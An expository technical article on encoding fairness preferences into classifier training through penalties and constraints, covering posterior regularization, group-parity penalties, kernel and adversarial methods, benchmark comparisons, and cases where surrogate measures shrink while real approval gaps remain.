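# Teaching classifiers moral and normative preferences through training penalties and constraints

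## How a value judgement can enter a classifier's training

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applications into approve or refuse. In supervised learning, developers collect past cases and the answer each one received, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. The description of a case is the input, written x, and the recorded answer is the label, written y. For a bank, x might include an applicant's income, debts, years in work and postcode, and y might record whether a loan officer approved the application.

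The search needs a measure of error. A loss function ℓ compares the model's output with the label and returns a number that is small when the two agree. Most classifiers use the log loss: if the model gave the recorded label a probability of 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11; if it gave that label a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The model f has adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters θ, and training adjusts them to make the average loss over the n training cases as low as possible:

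minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

This formula does not distinguish good labels from bad ones. If loan officers used to refuse qualified applicants from one group, a model that also refuses them will have a lower loss than one that approves them.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows how little labelling bias it takes for a classifier to learn to reject everyone in a group. The population has an advantaged Group A and a disadvantaged Group B. Even the best possible classifier errs on a share η of each group, because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. A biased labeller then marks each true positive in Group B as negative with probability ν. If η = 1/3, two thirds of the Group B applicants whom the best classifier would approve are true positives, so the share of these applicants still labelled positive is (2/3)(1 − ν). Once ν exceeds one quarter,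 that share falls below half, and refusing everyone in Group B gives the fewest errors on the training data.

### Four places to put the judgement

Suppose the bank holds that group membership should not decide who gets a loan. It can act on that view at four points.

A developer can change the labels, for instance by asking a panel to decide old applications again under better instructions. Developers of moral classifiers, which learn from people's verdicts on described situations, rely entirely on labels to convey values. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), flipping some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative harmed the model's fairness considerably more than removing some of the group's examples from the training data.

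A value judgement can enter through the training data, when developers drop, copy or reweight cases. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) uses reweighting. It assumes that a well-meaning but biased labeller has distorted an unknown set of unbiased labels, and it computes weights for the training cases so that ordinary training on the weighted set yields an unbiased classifier.

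A developer can apply a value judgement by adding rules after training, such as a separate approval threshold for each group. Alternatively, the developer can keep the data and labels the same and change the training objective, so that models are judged on more than how well they fit the labels.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark of ten fairness methods, sorts such methods by whether they intervene before, during or after training. Editing the data before training requires access to the training set, which an outside party often lacks. Changing the objective during training requires control of the training run. Applying group-specific thresholds after training requires the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision, which may be unlawful or impossible.

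### Loss plus penalty, and the Bayesian reading

The general form of a changed objective is

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + λ R(θ)

The regulariser, or penalty, R is a score that is higher for models the designer disfavours, however well they fit the labels. The penalty weight λ sets how much R counts. For the bank, R might be the gap between the two groups' approval rates, one of the penalties on group differences.

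In an invented example, the search has come down to two models. The first has an average loss of 0.30 and an approval gap of 0.20, and the second has a loss of 0.33 and a gap of 0.05. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.32 and 0.335, so training selects the first model. At λ = 0.5 they are 0.40 and 0.355, so it selects the second. The switch comes at λ = 0.2. Under a penalty, a model with a larger gap can still be selected if it fits the data well enough, whereas the constraint R ≤ 0.05 would exclude the first model no matter how well it fitted.

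There is a well-known way to read the penalty as a belief. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a model after seeing the data, called the posterior, as proportional to the probability of the data under that model times the model's prior probability p(θ). Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log p(θ | data) = Σ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) − log p(θ) + constant

The first term on the right is the total log loss. Dividing everything by n gives the average log loss minus (1/n) log p(θ), and the most probable model is the one that minimises this quantity. Comparing it with the penalised objective, the two coincide when

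λ R(θ) = −(1/n) log p(θ) + constant, or equivalently p(θ) ∝ exp(−nλ R(θ))

So the penalty is, up to scaling, the negative logarithm of a prior over models. In the textbook case, penalising the sum of squared parameters corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, which means the modeller considers large parameters improbable before seeing any data.

The penalty can be read as a prior only when the loss is a negative log-probability and exp(−nλR) can be scaled to sum to one. Even then, the n in the exponent causes a problem. An ordinary prior stays fixed as evidence accumulates, so its influence fades. With λ fixed and the loss averaged, the implied prior gets sharper with every added case, so its influence doesn't fade. In the example above, with 1,000 past applications and λ = 0.2, it would make the second model e³⁰ (about ten trillion) times more probable than the first before anyone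 had looked at the labels, which no one at the bank believes. The penalty does make good sense as a preference, because a million biased decisions are no better a reason to discriminate than a thousand.

### When the penalty depends on the data

A second difficulty with the Bayesian reading is that a prior over parameters should not depend on who applies for a loan, but the approval gap does. The same θ can produce a wide gap on one pool of applicants and none on another. Many penalties that express value judgements also depend on the data, because the judgements are about what a model does to people and only indirectly about its parameters.

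Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) give an account that covers such cases in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*. Their running example is a program that tags each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. Its designers know that every sentence should contain at least one verb, which is easy to state about the tags but very awkward to state about the program's parameters. "The approval gap should be at most five points" is the same kind of knowledge, since it concerns a classifier's decisions rather than its parameters.

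Carried over to the bank, the method runs as follows. Besides its labelled past applications (X′, Y′), the bank has a pile of applications X that nobody has decided. The model assigns a probability to every possible set of decisions Y on that pile. The bank picks a quantity φ(X, Y) that it can compute from a full set of decisions, here Group A's approval rate minus Group B's, and a bound b. Let Q be the collection of all probability distributions q over decisions for which the expected value of φ is at most b. Training then maximises

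log p(Y′ | X′, θ) + log p(θ) − min over q in Q of KL(q(Y) ‖ p(Y | X, θ))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they coincide. The first term is fit to the labels. The second is a genuine prior over parameters, which keeps its own place in the formula. The third is the penalty, and it is the distance between what the model predicts for these particular applicants and the nearest set of predictions that the bank would accept.

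The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the model held fixed, it finds the acceptable distribution closest to the model's current predictions, which has the form

q(Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) exp(−μ φ(X, Y))

with μ ≥ 0 just large enough for the bound to hold. In effect it shifts probability away from sets of decisions with a wide gap. Then, with q held fixed, it adjusts θ to bring the model's predictions towards q and to fit the labelled cases. If the bank is unsure that its bound is achievable, it can permit violations at a cost. Ganchev and colleagues show that capping the violations and charging for them trace out the same family of solutions.

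The bound is guaranteed only on average over the model's uncertainty, so an actual set of decisions can violate it. The trained model may also violate it somewhat on new applicants.

Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012), in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*, rewrote Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem in which the posterior is the distribution over models that best balances closeness to the prior against fit to the data. They point out that once a designer adds further conditions, the solution may be one that no Bayesian updating could produce, even starting from a different model. Ganchev and colleagues also discuss a way to keep the Bayesian interpretation, proposed by Liang and colleagues (2009), who treat the bound b as a noisy measurement of the true labels, so that the condition becomes one more piece of evidence. This interpretation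 is natural for the condition on verbs but a fiction for the bank, which has not measured anything when it decides that approval rates ought to be close.

The word "prior" therefore fits the role such a preference plays in training but describes its content poorly. In this looser sense, a normative prior is a preference about how a model ought to behave that is set before training rather than learned from the task labels.

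### Being right about the data and being right

A statistical prior is an assumption about the world, and modellers can test it by measuring accuracy on cases held back from training. For example, a penalty on large parameters assumes that small ones are a good guess. If the assumption is right, the penalty will improve accuracy on the held-back cases, and if accuracy falls, the modeller should drop the penalty. The same test can mislead when the prior is normative, because the held-back cases usually come from the same source as the training cases and have the same labellers. A model that corrects the labellers' bias will therefore score lower.

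A monotonicity constraint requires that raising a given input, with all others fixed, never lowers the model's score. Statisticians have long imposed such constraints to help models generalise. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, impose them to prevent responses they consider morally wrong. In their toy example, a model that scores résumés learns age discrimination from its training samples and marks down candidates with many years of experience. They warn that a constraint imposed for ethical reasons "may actually hurt test accuracy" if the training and test data are biased, though accuracy barely changed on their three real datasets.

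In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan argue that researchers cite label bias as the reason to build fair models, then fail to account for it when they score those models. In experiments that varied the amount and type of bias, they found that fairness can often improve accuracy once the scoring takes the bias into account. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that every experiment used synthetic data and that the method assumes its unlabelled data is fair.

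Defrance and colleagues later ran the comparison on real records. Their dataset labels each of 856 school pupils with both people's guesses about how the pupil would do and how the pupil actually did. They trained models on the guesses and tested them against both sets of labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses but more accurate when tested against the real outcomes, where the methods that had looked best on the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse. This is the most direct evidence available here, but it comes from one small dataset, and even real school results probably contain some bias.

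There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Blum and Stangl analyse a training procedure that may only consider classifiers with equal true positive rates in both groups, a condition known as equal opportunity. Under this condition, a classifier that refuses everyone in Group B must also refuse everyone in Group A, which produces many errors on Group A's uncorrupted labels. The best classifier for the true data still satisfies the condition on the corrupted data, because the labeller flipped positives at random and so left the true positive rate among the remaining ones unchanged. Given enough data, training recovers that classifier exactly. The proof requires that Group A is large, the labels are not too noisy, and the two groups have the same underlying rate of positives. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, which is often disputed in lending.

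If lower test accuracy never counts against a normative prior, anybody can defend a bad one by calling the labels biased. *How to be fair?* (2024) provides one check by deriving conditions that a dataset must meet if it was produced by biased labelling in a world where both groups truly have equal rates. Of two example datasets, one probably fails these conditions and the other could meet them. A second set of labels is a better check when one is available. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) proposes generating fair labels from a causal model and measuring accuracy against those. This is coherent, but if the generated labels rest on the same assumption as the penalty, high accuracy on them shows only that the training worked.

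A normative prior does not have to reduce accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) points to projects that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had. But sometimes accuracy does fall, as it would if a bank declined to use postcodes that do predict repayment. Better labels would not show that choice to be more accurate, so the bank would have to defend it on moral grounds.

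### "Ethical priors" and what a penalty has to add

*Embedding Ethical Priors into AI Systems*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed applying the Bayesian idea to ethics in general. Developers would choose principles such as respect for life, express them as probability distributions, and let training update them. The most detailed example is medical diagnosis, where the principle that missing a life-threatening condition is worse than a false alarm becomes an 80% probability of a serious diagnosis and a 20% probability of a minor one. Developers would generate random symptoms, assign diagnoses in that proportion, and train a network on them for 50 passes, then on real patient data for 100 more. For other principles, people would rate scenarios (for respect on a scale of 1 to 5, say), a model would learn the ratings, and its parameters would become the starting point for the main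 system.

The main objection in the comments is that these are not priors over models, because a prior must score models and the post collects and scores situations. Scored situations are ordinary training data, and anyone who has them can train on them directly. The same commenter added that starting from ethically trained parameters and then doing the rest of the training seemed unlikely to work and reverses the usual order for language models, in which developers refine behaviour last. Another commenter thought the post had assumed the hard part, putting ethics into numbers, was already solved. The reply was that an approximation is better than nothing.

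The objection about scoring is right about the diagnosis recipe. The symptoms in the synthetic data are random, so the data can teach the network only to answer "serious" four times in five regardless of the patient, and 100 passes over real cases may well erase even that. The objection is less fair to the post's suggestion of adding weighted penalty terms to the objective, since a penalty does score models. But the post's example is "minimize harm", and it doesn't explain how to compute harm, so the second commenter's complaint applies in full to that example.

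Ganchev and colleagues had already derived the same point formally. If the acceptable set Q contains just one labelling of the undecided cases, their penalty reduces to the ordinary loss on those labels. A bank that can specify the right decision for every application therefore gains nothing by treating those decisions as a regulariser rather than as labels.

A penalty is useful when it carries something that the available labels do not. It can address a property of a whole set of decisions, such as an approval gap, which a panel could not record by labelling applications one at a time. It can also constrain how the model responds to an input in regions where the bank has few or no past applicants, which is where Wang and Gupta found flexible models most prone to objectionable behaviour. The penalty must still influence the model when the labels conflict with it, as in Blum and Stangl's corrupted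 files, where more data of the same kind would only have confirmed the mistake. The designer must also be able to compute it, so "fair" or "harmless" has to be replaced with a measurable quantity, even though a model could satisfy that measure without being fair or harmless.

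## Penalties on differences between groups

The approval gap is one of many penalties that compare a model's outputs for two or more groups of people and increase the training loss when those outputs differ. They vary in which differences they count and in how much detail they use, from a pair of averages to the full distribution of scores.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Write S for an applicant's group, Y for the recorded label and Ŷ for the model's decision, where 1 stands for the favourable answer. Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

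P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

Equalised odds means equal rates among people who have the same label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The case y = 1 compares true positive rates, and the case y = 0 compares false positive rates. Equal opportunity, the condition in Blum and Stangl's proof, keeps only the comparison for y = 1. Researchers usually report departures from these conditions as gaps in percentage points, but a common legal measure in the United States is a ratio. Under the "80% rule", one group's approval rate should be at least four fifths of the other's. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) uses this rule as its measure of fairness.

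Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, survey a long catalogue of such definitions and point to formal proofs that some of them cannot hold together. For demographic parity and equalised odds the proof is short. Suppose a share p_A of Group A and p_B of Group B have positive labels, and equalised odds holds with true positive rate t and false positive rate u. Each group's approval rate is then pt + (1 − p)u, and the difference between the two groups is

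(p_A − p_B)(t − u)

This is zero only if the groups have the same share of positive labels, or if t = u, in which case creditworthy applicants are no more likely to get a loan than other applicants in their group. A bank whose records show different repayment rates for the groups therefore has to choose between the two conditions.

The choice between demographic parity and equalised odds depends on how far the bank trusts its labels. Zafar and colleagues favour demographic parity when past decisions may be biased and nobody knows the true proportions. They think it can be misleading when reliable outcomes exist, because real differences may then explain unequal approval rates. Equalised odds treats the labels as correct. If loan officers wrongly refused creditworthy people from Group B, both the penalty and the loss count those people as negatives, so a model can refuse them again without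 increasing either. Blum and Stangl's result avoids this problem because it assumes that the labeller errs at random.

Withholding group membership from a model is not enough to produce demographic parity. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, illustrate this with an earlier analysis of the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 0.19. A simple classifier trained on all the features widened the gap in its predictions to 0.34. Without the gender feature the gap was still 0.28, because other features carry information about gender. Women with high incomes were a small minority of the records, and Kamishima and colleagues attribute the widening to learning algorithms discarding rare patterns in order to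 generalise.

### Penalties on average scores

Training changes the parameters θ in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the objective. An approval rate gives these steps no direction, because a small change in θ usually moves nobody across the approval threshold and so leaves the rate exactly where it was. Designers therefore use a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The simplest surrogate replaces each decision with the model's score f(x), a number between 0 and 1, and penalises the squared gap between the groups' mean scores:

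R = (f̄_A − f̄_B)²

To aim for equalised odds, the designer computes this gap separately among people with positive labels and among people with negative labels, then adds the two.

A small invented example shows how such a penalty acts. Groups A and B are the same size, 60% of the labels in Group A are positive and 40% in Group B, and the model can only give each group a single score, a or b. The loss is half the squared error in each group, so training minimises

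½(a − 0.6)² + ½(b − 0.4)² + λ(a − b)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives (a − 0.6) + 2λ(a − b) = 0 and (b − 0.4) − 2λ(a − b) = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the fitted gap:

a − b = 0.2 / (1 + 4λ)

With no penalty the gap is 0.20, as in the labels. At λ = 0.25 it is 0.10, with scores of 0.55 and 0.45. At λ = 1 it is 0.04, and at λ = 10 it is about 0.005. The gap never reaches zero at any finite λ, because the slope of the penalty shrinks in proportion to the gap, while the loss is still lowest at scores of 0.6 and 0.4. If the penalty is on the absolute gap |a − b| instead, its slope stays constant, and the fitted gap falls as 0.2 − 2λ until it reaches zero at λ = 0.1. Both versions penalise differences in scores rather than decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.52 and 0.48 would still lead to approval for everyone in Group A and nobody in Group B.

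Zafar and colleagues use the distance between an applicant and the decision boundary, the line or surface that separates approvals from refusals. This distance d(x) is positive on the approval side and negative on the other. With z = 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, and z̄ for the average of z, they limit the covariance between group and distance:

| (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) | ≤ c

If a share π of applicants has z = 1, this covariance equals π(1 − π) times the difference between the two groups' mean distances, so it is another gap in averages, measured in distance rather than probability. Its advantage is that the problem is convex for linear classifiers such as logistic regression, which means that any minimum training finds is the lowest loss possible at that level of covariance. Zafar and colleagues write the limit as a constraint but note that a penalty with a suitable weight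 is equivalent. They also reverse the problem and minimise the covariance subject to a cap on the loss, for employers who must show that they caused as little disparity as their business needs allow.

Two groups can have the same mean distance from the boundary and still have different shares of people above it. Zafar and colleagues say they observed the link between covariance and the ratio of approval rates in data and did not derive it. In their experiments on the Adult dataset and a bank's marketing records, lower covariance went with a higher ratio. On the bank data, however, the classifiers closed the gap only by giving fewer favourable predictions to the better-off group, a form of levelling down.

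Kamishima and colleagues took their penalty from information theory. The mutual information between a decision and a group measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(Ŷ; S) = Σ P(ŷ, s) ln [ P(ŷ, s) / (P(ŷ) P(s)) ]

It is zero exactly when the two are independent, which is demographic parity. Their penalty, the prejudice remover, estimates it from the model's own probabilities:

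R = Σᵢ Σ_y P(y | xᵢ, sᵢ) ln [ P̂(y | sᵢ) / P̂(y) ]

Here P̂(y | s) is the average probability that the model assigns to the answer y within group s, and P̂(y) is the average over everyone. Training minimises the sum of the log loss, η times this penalty, and a standard penalty on large parameters, where η has the same role as λ.

The logarithm in the formula is the same for everyone in a group, so for a yes-or-no decision the sum depends only on the groups' sizes and average scores. In the two-group example, average scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a mutual information of 0.0201, and half the squared gap is 0.0200. The prejudice remover is therefore nearly proportional to the squared-gap penalty when the groups are close to parity, and its effect on training weakens in the same way as the gap shrinks.

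The original version fits a separate set of weights for each group, so the bank would have to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. Zafar and colleagues object that this treats people differently because of their group, which anti-discrimination law often forbids. Their method needs the group only during training, and it performed about as well as the prejudice remover, slightly better on Adult and slightly worse on the bank data. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, reports that the prejudice remover in the open-source toolkit AIF360 works only for logistic regression and only with a two-valued group attribute.

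Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, remove several of these limits. They let S be a combination of attributes, such as race and sex together, and let the prediction take more than two values. They also replace Ŷ in the formula with whichever quantity the chosen fairness condition is about. Conditioning on Y = 1 gives equal opportunity, and a weighted sum gives equalised odds:

R = w₀ I(Ŷ; S | Y = 0) + w₁ I(Ŷ; S | Y = 1), with both weights positive

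A designer who compared eight groups in pairs would have 28 gaps to track, whereas mutual information is a single number. But mutual information gives little weight to small groups, because it weights each group's departure from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. Suppose 99% of applicants have an approval rate of 50% and the remaining 1% have a rate of 20%. The penalty is about 0.002, the same as for a gap of roughly six percentage points between two groups of equal size. A designer worried about the small group would need to reweight the formula.

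Small groups also make the estimate unreliable. Training usually processes data in small batches, and Monnier and colleagues compute the penalty within each batch, which works only if every batch represents every group well. They tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where one of their four groups is hundreds of times larger than another. An ordinary batch of around a hundred images will therefore often contain nobody from the rarest group. Zafar and colleagues had earlier had a similar problem on Adult, where the smallest racial category made up 0.8% of the records and their classifier never fully matched that category's rate to the others.

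### Penalties on the whole distribution of scores

Two groups can have the same average score and still be treated unequally. Suppose every applicant in Group A scores 0.5, while half of Group B scores 0.3 and the other half 0.7. The squared gap between the means is zero, but with an approval threshold of 0.6 the bank would approve half of Group B and none of Group A. A designer who wants equal approval rates at every threshold needs the two groups to have the same distribution of scores.

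Kernel methods compare the score distributions of two groups by comparing the scores of people in pairs. A kernel κ is a function that measures how similar two scores are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, κ(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards zero as they move apart, with σ controlling how quickly it falls. Let K_AA be the average similarity between two members of Group A, K_BB the average within Group B, and K_AB the average between a member of A and a member of B. If group makes no difference to the scores, people's scores should be as similar, on average, to those of the other group as to those of their own.

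The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, is a general measure of dependence that builds on this idea. It asks whether pairs of people who are alike in one respect, here their group, also tend to be alike in another, here their score. With two groups it reduces to

HSIC ∝ K_AA + K_BB − 2K_AB

where the constant depends only on the groups' shares of the population. If the designer takes κ(u, v) to be simply the product uv, the right-hand side becomes (f̄_A − f̄_B)², exactly the squared-gap penalty. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. In the example above, with σ = 0.2, the three averages are 1, 0.57 and 0.61, and the right-hand side is 0.35 even though the means agree. The same expression is the square of the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which researchers often apply to a network's internal representation of each case instead of its final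 score.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, combine the same three averages through logarithms:

R = log K_AA + log K_BB − 2 log K_AB

This penalty estimates the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence between the groups' score distributions p and q, which is −log[(∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²)]. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as they overlap less. It depends on the angle between the distributions, treated as vectors, whereas MMD depends on the straight-line distance between them. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the penalty less sensitive to differences of scale that have nothing to do with group. The calculation uses every pair of people in a batch, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size, as it does for HSIC.

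They also offer a theoretical reason to prefer it. When both distributions are Gaussian, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they take to mean that it bounds unfairness more tightly. The inequality does not support that conclusion. It implies that a model with a small Kullback–Leibler divergence also has a small Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, but a designer who minimises the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence needs a small value of it to imply a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. Taking smaller values also doesn't make a penalty better, since the designer can always raise its weight, so the case for this penalty has to rest on experiments.

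### Adversaries and hidden representations

Another way to detect dependence is to train a second model to find it. In adversarial debiasing, an adversary h tries to guess each person's group from the classifier's output, and the classifier earns a reward when the guesses are wrong:

minimise over f, maximise over h: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − λ (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(f(xᵢ)), sᵢ)

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) train the classifier and the adversary together by gradient reversal in *FFB*, a benchmark of penalties on group differences. The adversary learns as usual to guess the group from the classifier's outputs. The classifier receives the same corrections with the sign flipped, which pushes it towards outputs that make the group harder to guess.

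The method is closely related to the prejudice remover. If the adversary uses the log loss and guesses as well as possible, its average loss equals the uncertainty about the group that remains once the score is known, so raising that loss lowers the mutual information between group and score. A real adversary guesses less well than this, so the penalty can be low either because the scores carry no information about the group or because the adversary has not learned to find it. Each model also trains against the latest version of the other, so its objective keeps changing. Monnier and colleagues estimate mutual information by counting, partly to avoid adversarial training.

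Designers can also act on the representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes inside itself on the way to an answer. If the representation contains no trace of the group, the later layers cannot use it. Tartaglione and Grangetto (2020), in *A non-discriminatory approach to ethical deep learning*, pursue this aim with a penalty they name NDR, for non-discriminatory regularisation. They divide the network into an early part, which is supposed to remove the group, and a later part, which performs the task. At the point of division they rescale each case's representation to length one and compute gᵢⱼ, the cosine of the angle between the representations of cases i and j. The penalty is

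R = (1/C) Σ_c (1/2M_c) | Σ_{i≠j} gᵢⱼ |

where C is the number of groups, M_c is the number of cases from group c in the batch, and the inner sum runs over pairs within that group. Minimising it pushes the representations of people in the same group towards right angles. The reasoning is that if all of them are at right angles, the group has no feature in common.

In their main experiment, on the UTKFace collection of over 20,000 face photographs, they trained the network to classify gender and used the penalty to hide which of five ethnic categories a face belonged to. The penalty term fell from 0.78 to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 93.84% to 91.75%. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, they trained the network to tell odd from even while hiding the digit itself. With a penalty weight of 0.1, accuracy fell from 99.32% to 97.41% when they placed the penalty after the first layer,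 but only to 99.15% when they placed it near the output, because the additional layers before it had more capacity to separate the two kinds of information. With a weight of 1, accuracy fell to 95.54% with the penalty after the first layer and 93.23% with it near the output.

To test whether the penalty had removed information about the group from the representation, Tartaglione and Grangetto ran a clustering algorithm on a compressed version of it. Some clusters matched an ethnic category or a digit without the penalty, and none did with it. This test is weak because clustering can miss information that a trained classifier would find, and putting members of the same group at right angles to each other does not remove information about the group. Suppose a representation has four units. One member of Group A activates only unit 1 and another only unit 2, while two members of Group B activate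 only units 3 and 4 respectively. Every pair within a group is at right angles, so the penalty is zero, but checking whether unit 1 or 2 is active identifies the group perfectly. Tartaglione and Grangetto also did not compare the gender classifier's error rates on faces of different ethnicities, so the experiment does not show that the penalty, which lowered accuracy by two points, led to more equal treatment.

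### How the penalties compare

Results are hard to compare across papers because researchers prepare the same data in different ways. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies in earlier papers on the Adult dataset differed by as much as 17 percentage points. To compare the methods available in 2023, they ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets of personal records and face photographs, using the same data preparation and networks for every method. They scored the results on six measures of performance and nine of fairness. The methods included gap penalties, the prejudice remover, HSIC, adversarial debiasing and ordinary training with no penalty.

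HSIC gave the best overall trade-off between performance and fairness. Its lead was clearest on tabular records, and it did relatively worse on photographs. For most methods, a larger penalty weight produced a smaller gap, as in the two-group example. But the results of adversarial debiasing were scattered, and changing the weight did not reliably move them in either direction, so a designer would have trouble using it to reach a particular gap. In a separate test on classifying toxic online comments, changing the weight did not affect the gap in positive rates. Across methods and datasets, fairness scores usually varied more from run to run than accuracy did, so a good score from a single training run is poor evidence that a method is fair.

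Han and colleagues also trained ordinary models ten times on each dataset to check whether there was bias to remove. Several standard datasets showed no stable bias. On the German credit data, the gap in positive rates between men and women was 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, and in a census task about predicting who had moved house it was under 0.2 points. On the Adult dataset, by contrast, the gap was 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.7. If a penalty appears to halve the gap on the German data, the
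 result may be due only to a favourable random split, which casts doubt on earlier papers that relied on that dataset.

Liu and colleagues later tested the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty against most of the same competing methods and averaged the results over ten random splits of each dataset. The table shows part of their results, in percentages and percentage points. COMPAS is a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending.

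| Penalty | Adult, by gender: accuracy | Gap in positive rates | Gap in true positive rates | COMPAS, by race: accuracy | Gap in positive rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 | 67.0 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Gap in mean scores | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 | 65.0 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| MMD | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 64.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| HSIC | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 | 64.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
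| Prejudice remover | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 67.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 65.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Every penalty greatly reduced the gap in positive rates but lowered accuracy on Adult by two to four percentage points. Liu and colleagues report full figures for three tabular datasets, each split once by gender and once by race. In these six cases, the prejudice remover had the smallest gap in positive rates four times and the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty twice. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty had the smallest gap in true positive rates in all six.

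On Adult, the four older penalties widened the gap in true positive rates, in one case more than doubling it to 20 points. This can happen because demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds. Suppose a model ranks people perfectly by income and gives a positive prediction to the top 20% of men and the top 20% of women, which satisfies demographic parity. In Kamishima and colleagues' example, 30% of the men have high incomes, so the model identifies two thirds of the high-income men. Only 11% of the women have high incomes, so it identifies all of them. The true positive rate is therefore 33 points higher for women.

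The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty kept the gaps in positive rates and true positive rates small on Adult. This is possible because equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates, places no condition on false positives. When one group has a smaller share of positive labels, a useful model can equalise both rates only by making more false positive predictions for that group. The penalised model could therefore still have a sizeable violation of equalised odds, which also covers false positives.

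Each row of the table reflects one tuned setting, so some of the differences may come from the penalties' weights rather than their forms. Liu and colleagues also varied the weights and plotted the gap in positive rates against accuracy. On Adult, the gap rose sharply once accuracy passed about 82% for rival penalties and about 85% for their own Cauchy–Schwarz penalty. The corresponding figures were 63% and 65.5% on COMPAS, and 81% and 81.5% on a census income task. These plots are better evidence than the table, but they come from the researchers who proposed the penalty. HSIC also led overall in Han and colleagues' benchmark but not in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Han and colleagues' ranking is more neutral because they were comparing other people's methods, but they did not include the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty.

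There is less evidence for more than two groups. Monnier and colleagues tested their version of the mutual-information penalty on Adult, with eight groups based on race, sex and relationship status, and on CelebA, with a three-way prediction of hair colour. They report smaller disparities and modest losses of accuracy. Their experiments covered demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal accuracy across groups, but not the formula for equalised odds.

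## When the penalty is satisfied but the value behind it is not

Benchmarks measure how far a penalty narrows a gap between groups. The bank wanted a narrower gap because it believed that group membership should not decide who gets a loan, and presumably because it hoped the disadvantaged group would end up better off. A model can have a penalty close to zero and still meet neither goal.

### Small surrogates and unequal decisions

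Zafar and colleagues used a surrogate that compares the groups' mean distances from the decision boundary, and reported that it gives "fine-grained control" over fairness. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) tested that surrogate and a closely related one on six datasets in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, and also measured the actual gap in positive decisions between the groups.

Part of the problem is visible in the algebra. Write an applicant's distance from the boundary as d(x) = g(x) + b, where b is a constant that the model adds for everyone. The surrogate is the difference between the groups' means:

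(ḡ_A + b) − (ḡ_B + b) = ḡ_A − ḡ_B

The constant determines where the boundary lies, but it cancels out of the surrogate. Training can therefore move the boundary, changing who gets a loan and the size of the approval gap, without changing the surrogate.

Distances also have no upper limit. Suppose Group A has 100 members and a mean distance one unit higher than Group B's. Moving one of them 100 units towards refusal closes the gap but changes at most one decision. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg found that flexible models tend to reduce the surrogate in roughly this way, by shifting a few people's scores.

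In one test, simple linear classifiers predicted whether people in the CelebA photographs were smiling, using 38 other labels for each picture. Constraining the surrogate to zero in training reduced it from 0.51 to 0.02 on new cases, but the gap between men and women in positive predictions fell only from 25 points to 21. Another classifier had a gap of 2 points but a surrogate of 0.42, so a designer who went by the surrogate would have rejected it. On the Adult census records, a flexible classifier's surrogate fell from 0.52 to 0.02, but its gap fell only from 21 points to 20. A linear classifier closed the gap on Adult, but its error rate rose from 19% to 24%, which is the error rate of a model that gives everyone the same answer.

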